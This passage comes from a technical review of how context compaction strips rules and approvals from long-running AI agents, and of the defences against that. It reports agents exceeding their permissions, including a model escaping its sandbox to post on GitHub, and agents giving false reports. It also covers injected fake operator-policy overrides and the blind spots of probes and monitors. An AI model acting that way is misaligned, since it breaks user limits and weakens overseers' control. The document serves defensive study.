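Both measures show a serious loss in the invented example, but they disagree in the real test, where effective retention is only 0.28 but decay is only about 4 points. Effective retention compares the summary with a rule placed right before the request, and gpt-oss-120b followed the rule much less reliably when it was at the start of a long history. Even the intact history would score only about 0.36, so most of the shortfall from 1 existed before compaction, which removed roughly a quarter of the effect the rule still had. Decay is therefore the better measure of what compaction did, while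 effective retention better shows how far the agent falls short of following the rule as well as it could.

Effective retention also compares a short text with a long one. One method, which deletes words it rates as unimportant, preserved none of the constraints in the tool-use test but still scored 0.075. The shorter length alone may have changed the model's answers. To correct for this, researchers would also need the compliance rate for a summary of a history that never contained the rule.

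When investigators rerun a failure with a missing rule restored, it matters where they put the rule. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) describes an agent recovering a production service. The agent's compacted context kept the goal and the option of rolling back to an earlier version, but omitted the requirement to wait for the release owner's approval. Restoring the requirement prevented the violation in the same task and environment. Across the paper's tests, agents overstepped their limits in 87% of runs when compaction omitted the constraints and in none when it kept them.

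Such a result shows that the missing text was enough to cause the failure. But if the investigator adds the rule at the end of the context, the rule becomes recent as well as present, which could also correct an agent that already had the rule in its context but gave it little weight. In a fair rerun, the investigator restores the rule to its original position, with its original wording and speaker.

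### What other tests can and can't see

Auditing summaries takes less work than rerunning tasks. Someone lists the instructions in force before a compaction, and a judge, usually another model, checks whether a reader could recover each one from the summary. An audit can catch a deleted instruction before the deletion does any harm, but it can't show whether the agent would have obeyed that instruction. It also misses any instruction that isn't on the list, and in a long session a model usually has to compile the list too.

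Judges agree well when the rules are explicit. In Wang's study, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same verdict on 98.5% of 1,985 summaries. Salle and colleagues had a person label 110 summaries of the ProgramBench task without seeing the model's verdicts. Agreement between the person and the model, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.80 for the rule requiring original work to 0.96 for the internet ban. In 16 of the 21 disagreements, the model judged that the summary had kept a rule and the person judged that it had not, so the audit probably understated the losses.

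Judges don't always agree. For constraints from real coding sessions, two judges put the loss at 19% and 24.5%. Chen's judges agreed only 62% to 83% of the time. A difference of a few percentage points between two compactors could therefore come from the choice of judge.

An audit that checks only for required outputs can miss the weakening, because prohibitions can begin to fail while those outputs still appear. Gamage calls this stretch of a session the "Zone of Exploitation" because an attacker could use it while the usual checks looked normal.

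**Asking who authorised an action** is more informative if the agent has to identify the message that authorised it. A program can then check that the principal sent that message before the action, which can expose an invented approval or one attributed to the wrong speaker. In the customer-service tasks, checking the booking record would have exposed the false claim about the booking's age. The check can't show that the agent relied on the message it cited, and someone still has to judge whether the message covers the action. The tester should ask in a copy of the session, since the question could remind the agent of a rule it had lost.

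Comparing an agent's account with a log also produces some errors. Fayyazi and colleagues used a model to compare final reports with logs. Of the reports it labelled false, 89% to 91% were false, and it found 86% to 87% of all the false reports.

**Repeated tests over an agent's life** can reveal failures that build up in memory. Zhu and colleagues test an agent at ten checkpoints between its 8th and 50th sessions, and extend some experiments to 200 sessions. The agent can read its memory at a checkpoint but can't change it, so the test doesn't affect later sessions. When the agent gives a wrong answer, two reruns help locate the fault. One gives the agent the relevant entries from its own memory, so it doesn't have to find them. The other gives it the relevant passages from the original history, so it doesn't have to rely on what it stored either.

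Suppose accuracy is 55% normally, 70% when the agent receives the right entries and 90% when it receives the original passages. Search failures then account for 15 points of lost accuracy, storage failures for 20, and failures to use the information for the remaining 10. Zhu's team uses such figures to decide where to start repairs, not as an exact division of causes.

The same design could test how agents handle permissions. A tester could give an agent a permission in session 5, withdraw it in session 20, and later assign tasks that tempt the agent to use it. Tasks are better than direct questions here, because questions overstate how well agents apply what they remember. Shen proposes measuring how many expired goals an agent detects and how many of its warnings are correct, but gives no data.

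**Probes of internal representations** can detect a violation before the agent acts. Fayyazi and colleagues trained one on a model's activations after it had finished reasoning but before it wrote the tool call. The probe flagged 84% to 98% of violations, depending on the model, and wrongly flagged 7% to 14% of authorised critical actions. Its overall score was 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model that read the agent's written reasoning scored about 0.02 higher.

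The probe was more useful when the researchers told agents to keep permissions out of their reasoning. A group of probes then scored 0.88 at predicting false reports, compared with 0.65 for the model reading the text. Probes need access to a model's activations, which customers of commercial models don't normally have.

A probe may also miss the failure that compaction causes. Fayyazi's team thinks their probe detects the model's belief that an action is unauthorised, and the study concentrates on agents that had read the deciding fact. An agent that has lost a rule may have no such belief. Its activations could then look much like those of an agent with permission, and the probe would not flag the action. Auditing the summary would be the better test in that case.

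### Telling five failures apart

An investigator needs four records: the exact text the model received when it acted, the original messages with their senders, any checks on claimed approvals, and a dated history of each grant. Suppose the agent recovering the production service rolls it back, and the release owner objects. The records could show any of the following:

- **Deleted:** the requirement to wait is in the original messages but not in the text the model received.
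- **Ignored:** the requirement was in that text, and nothing there appeared to lift it.
- **Misattributed:** the text credits "go ahead with the rollback" to the owner, but the agent wrote it.
- **Wrongly treated as verified:** another agent reported that the owner had approved, and nobody checked.
- **Out of date:** the owner did approve a rollback, but for yesterday's release.

Several of these can happen together. The table lists the log entry or rerun that distinguishes between each pair. Each rerun starts from the saved text and changes one thing.

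| Possible explanations | What separates them |
|---|---|
| Deleted or ignored | The text the model received. If the rule is missing, restore it and see whether the agent stops |
| Deleted or misattributed | The original sender of the "go ahead". Correct the speaker without restoring the rule |
| Deleted or wrongly treated as verified | The record of checks. Mark the claim as unverified without restoring the rule |
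| Deleted or out of date | The grant's history. Add the date and scope of the old approval without restoring the rule |
| Ignored or misattributed | The original sender. If the agent still acts with the speaker corrected, the wrong label doesn't explain the action |
| Ignored or wrongly treated as verified | The record of checks. Remove the claim of approval and see whether the agent still acts |
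| Ignored or out of date | The grant's history. Tell the agent that the approval has ended and see whether it still acts |
| Misattributed or wrongly treated as verified | The original messages, which show whether the harness credited words to the wrong speaker or correctly passed on another agent's unchecked claim |
| Misattributed or out of date | The original messages, which show whether the owner ever gave the approval |
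| Wrongly treated as verified or out of date | The record of checks, which shows whether anyone confirmed the approval while it was valid |

A model can behave differently each time it runs, so one rerun is weak evidence. The investigator should run both the original and the changed version several times and compare how often the agent acts in each. If the rule was in the agent's context throughout, reruns in short, new sessions can show whether the length of the original session was the cause.

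If nobody saved the text the model received, an investigator can rerun the model to show that a deletion would have caused the action, but not that a deletion occurred. The dated history of grants also has to come from outside the model's context. In Shen's example of the vendor email, an investigator couldn't find the problem even with a perfect copy of the text.

### What the records show in OpenAI's Slack case

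This procedure suits the incident described in OpenAI's July 2026 post. A long-running model had been told to post its results only to Slack, but it followed a benchmark's documentation and left its sandbox to submit them on GitHub.

To tell whether the Slack instruction had been deleted or ignored, an investigator would need the text the model received when it turned to GitHub, which OpenAI hasn't published. The company's remark that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs fits either explanation. If the instruction was missing, restoring it in its original place and rerunning the model from that point would show whether its absence mattered.

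The model may also have treated the documentation as having the authority of the people running the model. An investigator could test this by keeping the Slack instruction in view and changing only how the text identifies the documentation's author. Other possible explanations are that another agent passed on an approval or that the instruction changed. OpenAI's account mentions neither, but a short account could easily leave out such details.

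The model's search for a way around the sandbox is clearer evidence. The sandbox was still blocking the model at the time, so the loss of a sentence about Slack can't fully explain the search. This suggests that the model disregarded the restriction, although it may have treated the block as a technical fault. The published evidence isn't enough to establish why the model broke the Slack instruction itself.

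The order of events would help even without the full text. If the model had turned to GitHub before its first compaction, a faulty summary couldn't have been the cause. Salle and colleagues could rule out compaction this way for most of the rule-breaking Opus 4.6 runs.

### Detection while the agent is working

The harness has to save its records before it compacts anything. *Context Compaction Theory* points out that the model never again receives what a compaction discards, so the agent can't reconstruct the evidence later. A transcript of the conversation isn't enough, because it doesn't show which parts the model received at each step. The harness should save:

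- every message from a principal, with its sender, time and position in the sequence
- the full text sent to the model before and after the compaction, including the summary
- each claimed approval, with its source and the result of any check
- each change to a grant, and the versions of the model and harness in use
- each action the agent proposed, and whether it ran

Numbering the messages helps reveal a missing one. Fei and colleagues found that a check on the sender and order of messages, but not their count, would accept a list that left out a later cancellation.

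Even with good records, violations may be too rare for an operator to see a pattern. In a larger run with five models, Chen saw no violations in 270 episodes with the full history in view, but the 95% confidence interval for the violation rate extends to 1.4%. At that rate, an agent would have about an even chance of breaking the rule at least once in 50 similar requests.

Comparing two low rates takes far more data. In Salle's ProgramBench runs, the violation rate was 0.6% for dropped rules and 0.3% for kept ones. By a standard calculation, a study would need about 7,800 cases in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Salle's team had far fewer. The real requirement is even higher because cases from the same run aren't independent. If every test tempts the agent to break the rule, and violations rise from 0% to 30% as they did in Chen's main experiment, about 20 cases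 in each group would be enough. Deliberate tests are therefore much better at finding a weakness, but records of live work are needed to show how often it matters.

False alarms are also a bigger problem when violations are rare. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 critical actions, of which 10 are unauthorised, and a probe flags 90% of the unauthorised actions and 10% of the rest. It would raise 9 correct alarms and 99 false ones. A person who had to review all 108 flagged actions could soon start approving them without reading the requests. In one version of Fayyazi's system, a model handled the clear cases and a person saw only 25% of the requests.

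The consequences of a false alarm also depend on how the harness responds. If a summary audit wrongly flags a rule as missing, the harness can simply repeat the rule, which took about 47 tokens in Chen's tests. Stopping the agent could delay the work by hours if its user is away. Even repeating a rule can do harm if the user has withdrawn it, because the agent would then refuse work that she now permits. The harness should check the grant's history before it repeats an old rule.

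## How can actions be kept tied to verified authority?

The easiest protections to implement keep a principal's rule in the text the model reads, but they can't show who set the rule or whether it still applies. Verifying both requires records the agent can't write to and a check before each action.

### Keeping the instruction in view

The simplest place for a rule is the system message. Chen found that compaction doesn't weaken a rule there if the harness leaves that message untouched. But a condition that the user types halfway through a session isn't in the system message. If a harness copied it there, the condition would appear to come from the company, and the model might not let the user lift it.

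Chen's own method, Constraint Pinning, protects rules that arrive later. The harness copies each rule into a separate store that compaction can't alter. After every compaction, it restores the rules word for word and checks that the new context contains them.

Agents broke no pinned rules in 378 runs across seven models, even though half of the runs included an attempt to get the rule dropped. After ordinary compaction, the violation rate was 30%. Pinning took about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history, and didn't make agents overcautious. They completed 99% of 84 permitted requests, such as emailing a colleague when the rule banned only outside recipients, compared with 90% when the rule was in an uncompacted history. In a smaller test, prompting the model to distrust outside content didn't reduce violations (43% with the prompt, 40% without), because the prompt couldn't restore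 a rule that the summary had already lost.

Pinning is weaker when a message claims to lift the rule. In the recent conversation, Chen inserted an "OPERATOR POLICY UPDATE" that claimed to replace the pinned policies, and agents then broke the rule in 17% of 60 runs. When the pinned text stated that no conversation or tool could override it, the rate was 10%. The difference is about four runs and could be chance. Chen concludes that a model can't reliably tell a genuine update from an imitation if both arrive as text in the conversation, so genuine updates need a separate channel.

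Pinning also requires the harness to identify which sentences are rules. Wang and colleagues, who rebuilt Yue's inbox task, use a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, for this. It reads each new user message with the agent's previous message, which helps it interpret phrases such as "do that going forward". If it judges that an instruction would still apply after the user raised an unrelated subject several turns later, it saves a one-sentence version with the user's words that support it. The harness adds the saved list after every summary.

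The table shows the results as percentages, averaged over several compactors. The researchers measured compliance by having a model choose between two answers, only one of which followed the rule.

| Setting | Rules the extractor kept | Compliance with the summary alone | Compliance with the saved list added | Compliance with the original rule added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 93.7 | 54.4 | 96.2 | 98.4 |
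| Research | 95.1 | 53.7 | 96.3 | 96.0 |
| Chat | 90.3 | 53.9 | 93.4 | 94.4 |

The model did little better than guessing with the summary alone, but almost as well with the saved list as with the original rule. The extractor needs no training and took at most 13 seconds to process a chat history. The histories averaged 257 user messages.

If the extractor keeps each rule 93% of the time, and the losses are independent, it keeps all of a user's five rules only about 70% of the time. It did worst on rules about actions, such as not sending messages on the user's behalf, keeping 88% of them on average and 83% in chat, compared with 97% of preferences. An agent is also most likely to do something the user can't undo when it loses a rule about actions.

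Yue's condition might be harder to catch than the ones in the test. Those began with "For the rest of this session", while hers concerned one job and had no stated duration. The extractor has instructions to discard anything that may not persist, so it could have discarded "don't action until I tell you to".

The procedure adds new rules to the saved list and skips duplicates, but it has no step for removing a rule that the user withdraws. Even when a rule stays in the agent's context, the agent may not follow it, as the inbox experiment showed.

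### Keeping the speaker and the status

A saved approval is more useful if the harness also records who gave it and whether anyone has checked. Hu recommends storing this as structured data attached to the particular claim, where the checker can read it directly. For the Harlow invoice in the earlier example of a handoff, the record might contain:

- Claim: the manager approved a payment to Harlow
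- Limit: $9,800
- Condition: the purchase order has arrived
- Reported by: the planning agent
- Verified by: nobody

The agents could still describe the payment in their own words, but they would also pass along the record's number, which the checker would look up before approving anything. If a summary dropped the number, the checker would find no authorisation and refuse the payment.

The record of who authorised an action has to stay outside the text that models rewrite, because summarisers in Hu's tests often dropped a status field from a note. Hu didn't build a system that does this, so there are no figures for its cost or for how often an agent would attach the wrong record to an action.

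Tests of CaMeL, a research system that attaches authority to individual values such as an account number, provide some related evidence. Fei and colleagues tested it on 36 banking tasks in which hostile text had reached the agent before compaction, and the attacker's action succeeded in 3. With Progent, which derives permissions from the user's request, attacks succeeded in 31 of 100 cases after compaction, compared with 33 without protection. The samples were different, so the two systems' results aren't directly comparable.

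### A gate for the user's own words

Fei's group designed a stricter protection for Progent, called the witnessed-request gate. A simpler fix, telling the compactor to leave out account numbers, had still left the attacker's transfer permitted in 41% of banking cases. With the gate, the agent continues to work from the summary, but the authorizer reads only what the user typed. The gate works in three steps:

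1. When a user message arrives, the harness numbers it and adds a tag, a short code computed from the message with a secret key. Nobody without the key can produce a valid tag, and changing a single character makes the old tag invalid.
2. At compaction, a trusted program copies every tagged message unchanged and seals the complete list, in order, with a second tag. A model can summarise everything else for the agent.
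3. Before the authorizer writes a policy, the gate checks every tag, the seal and the number of messages. If all are correct, it releases the messages. If any check fails, the authorizer gets nothing and permits no actions.

In symbols, the tag on message i is

wᵢ = MAC_K(s, i, o, xᵢ)

and the seal on the list is

σ = MAC_K′(s, b, m, R)

Here MAC computes a tag, K and K′ are secret keys, s is the session, o is the message's origin, and xᵢ is its exact text. The number of compactions is b, the number of messages so far is m, and R is the ordered list of tagged messages. Including s and b prevents an attacker from reusing a sealed list from another session or an earlier compaction.

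The gate needs all three checks, as a cancelled request shows. Suppose the user writes "Delete all mail from Harlow" and then "Cancel that, keep it all". The table lists what could reach the authorizer if one check were missing.

| Missing check | What could reach the authorizer | Why the other two checks pass |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | "Delete all mail from Harlow", then a forged "Yes, go ahead" | The forgery takes the cancellation's number, so the order and the count look right |
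| Order | "Cancel that, keep it all", then "Delete all mail from Harlow" | Both messages are genuine and neither is missing |
| Completeness | "Delete all mail from Harlow" | The message is genuine and in its original position |

In each case, the user seems to want the deletion.

In 608 trials of eight attacks, the gate never released text that an attacker had supplied or a list with a message missing.

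The checks took 0.25 to 0.40 milliseconds per request and had little effect on the agent's work. With the summary presented as a tool result, the agent completed 19 of 40 tasks with the gate and 18 without it. Compaction had a larger effect, since the agent completed 27 tasks with its full history. When the agent used the gate and worked from the user's own messages instead of a summary, it completed 26 tasks. One attack succeeded in that version, compared with two in the uncompacted sessions. Where a policy written through the gate still permitted the attacker's action, the user's request had not specified the recipient.

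Some harnesses could use a simpler filter. Codex's automatic reviewer keeps the user's messages apart from the compacted history. A filter that Fei and colleagues built on the same principle gave the authorizer the same text as the gate in all 40 sessions. It failed when the records passed through a file that the agent could edit, because it then accepted genuine messages that an attacker had copied from elsewhere. If the harness keeps the user's messages where the agent can't write, it doesn't need the tags.

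The gate establishes where text came from, but not whether the user meant all of it. If a user pastes in an email, its contents count as the user's words. If the user tells the agent to pay the account in a notice, a false notice can still supply the account number. A language model also has to turn the messages into a policy, and it could misread a genuine cancellation. Fei's group tested the gate on replayed sessions and says the next settings to measure are long sessions, teams of agents and memory carried between sessions.

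### Keeping the grant current

Even an authentic approval can be out of date. The easiest limit to add is an expiry date. In the earlier Codex example, a one-day limit would have ended the rule for "git push" before the forced upload three weeks later. But it wouldn't have stopped a forced upload the same afternoon, because an expiry date doesn't narrow what a permission covers.

Actions can be kept tied to verified authority by limiting each permission to one task. PORTICO, for instance, withdraws access to a file once the part of the job that needed it ends. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, an opinion piece by a product developer, applies the idea to a single request. In its example, an employee, Emily, asks a company assistant for access to view a customer dashboard. The assistant shows her what it will submit. When she confirms, the system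 records the agent, her account, the dashboard and the only permitted action, which is to request viewing access once.

That permission expires if the agent doesn't use it. The receiving system compares the record with what the agent submits, and accepts a match only once. If the connection fails and the agent tries again, the system returns the original tracking number instead of creating a second request. The agent needs new confirmation from Emily for a different dashboard or a higher level of access.

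The confirmation is useful only if a person gave it. For riskier requests, the article recommends asking for something the agent can't produce, such as a passkey (a login credential held on the user's device) or a biometric check. Emily's circumstances may also change while she waits for approval, so a separate service checks that she is still eligible and that the approver still has authority over the dashboard before it grants access. If she no longer works with that customer, the request goes back for review.

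The article reports no measurements, but the design responds to an incident in testing. An assistant built to file access requests tried to change a permission itself after a tester mentioned that the dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. In the proposed design, the application would refuse the change because the assistant's credential can't change permissions. This restriction resembles the effect ceiling described earlier, but the application enforces it.

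Because frequent prompts can make users careless, a one-time permission suits a deletion or a payment better than routine file edits.

### What standards and official guidance cover

OAuth is a family of standards that lets software act on a person's account without having the password. Biometric Update explains how two of them could support Emily's request:

- OAuth Token Exchange lets the agent act for Emily under its own identity. It records both identities, so the application can distinguish the agent's call from hers.
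- Rich Authorization Requests let a request specify one action on one resource, such as viewing one dashboard, instead of a broad permission.

Emily's employer has to decide what she may delegate, and the application has to enforce that decision, because neither standard sets those limits. A record of both identities doesn't show that Emily asked for a particular action, or that she still wants it.

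A valid credential doesn't prove that whoever presents it is authorised to use it. Kovalsky, who works for the security vendor Netskope, describes the August 2025 theft of OAuth tokens (credentials that software presents to gain access) belonging to Drift, an AI sales agent. The attackers used the tokens to take data from more than 700 organisations. The tokens were genuine and gave broad access, so the attackers didn't need to break into Drift itself.

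On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, announced the first joint government guidance on agents with partners in the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. Australia's cyber security centre published the official text, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026). It tells organisations to anticipate what could go wrong and to maintain "ongoing visibility and assurance". It also suggests that they consider other, possibly less risky, ways to handle repetitive tasks. According to NCSC-NZ's *Joint Guidance*, the document covers risks from an agent's own behaviour as well as from attacks.

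According to the law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, the guidance recommends using security controls from the outset and starting gradually with lower-risk tasks. In Kovalsky's reading, its core instruction is to know what an agent can reach before granting it access, and to review this as its access changes. His company sells security products, so he has an interest in that reading.

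These steps limit the damage an agent can do, but they don't connect an action to a principal's decision. A list of everything Yue's agent could reach would have shown that it could trash mail, but not that she had told it to wait.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has proposed design principles for managing agents' identities. Biometric Update reports that the principles would separate the component that decides what to attempt from the component that decides what to allow. Fei's gate supports this separation, which raises the question of how much the model itself should be responsible for.

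### Better models or outside checks?

The case for relying on better models is that people give permission in ordinary language, which has to be interpreted. An outside record can prove that Yue typed "don't action until I tell you to", but something still has to decide whether moving an email to another folder counts as an action. A model can judge this in situations nobody listed in advance.

Training and prompting can also help. OpenAI reported that training a model to remember instructions kept it aligned for longer. Hu's instruction to accept only verified authorisations worked on two of the Qwen monitors. In another test, Hu told the summariser to preserve the source and status of each claim, which eliminated the effect of the lost label on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B and reduced it on the Qwen models.

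But the instruction to monitors also made Llama refuse many legitimate requests. Hu changed only the prompts, so these results don't show what training could achieve. A model trained on many examples of genuine and false approvals might do better.

The case for keeping authority outside the model is strongest when the text doesn't show whether an approval is genuine. The theorem by Fei and colleagues implies that, in this situation, training can't make a model reject more false approvals without also making it reject more genuine ones. An outside record also stays the same when a company replaces its model, and a persuasive message in the conversation can't change it.

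Rules enforced outside the agent can be too rigid, though. The explicit tool rules that Xu and colleagues tested stopped unauthorised actions but also blocked much of the required work. A model wrote those rules, so moving the decision outside the agent doesn't remove the need for a model with good judgement.

It is safer to keep the facts about authorisation outside the agent and use models to interpret them. Ordinary software can reliably check who sent a message, whether any later messages exist and whether a grant has expired. Working out what the message permits usually requires a model, which should read the user's original words instead of a summary. If a mistake would be hard to reverse, a person should confirm the specific action. For a rule about formatting or tone, pinning it in the agent's context is probably enough.

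### One email deletion from request to action

None of the studies above tests all of these methods together, but they could be combined in a task like Yue's as follows.

1. The user types "Suggest what to delete from my inbox, but don't delete anything until I confirm." The harness tags this as message 1, and the extractor saves the condition.
2. The agent reads several hundred emails, and the harness compacts the session. The agent receives a summary with the condition added at the end. The authorizer receives message 1 through the gate and writes a policy that permits reading mail but not deleting it.
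3. The agent tries to delete a newsletter anyway. The authorizer refuses, so the user's mail is safe even though the reminder failed.
4. The agent proposes ten emails. The harness shows the user the sender, subject and date of each one, taken from the mailbox and not from the agent's description. The user confirms with a passkey.
5. The harness tags the confirmation as message 2. It also stores a grant to move those ten emails, identified by number, to the trash once within the next hour.
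6. The agent requests the deletion. Immediately before it runs, the gate checks that both messages are genuine, complete and in order. The authorizer compares the ten numbers with the grant and checks that the agent hasn't used it and that it hasn't expired. Everything matches, so the mail system moves the emails to the trash.

If the agent adds an eleventh email, the request no longer matches the grant and the authorizer refuses it. If the user writes "wait, keep the one from the bank" before step 6, that correction becomes message 3. The harness should suspend the grant whenever a new message arrives, so the authorizer reads the correction before anything runs. The gate checks the number of messages, so a list with only the first two would fail.

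If every check passes, the records show that somebody with the user's passkey approved removing these ten emails. They also show that the harness had received no later message and that the agent stayed within the grant. This holds only if the harness works correctly and the agent can't reach the harness's keys.

The checks can't prove that the user read the list before confirming it, or that she had the right to delete the emails. An employee could give genuine, current approval to delete messages that her employer has a legal duty to keep.
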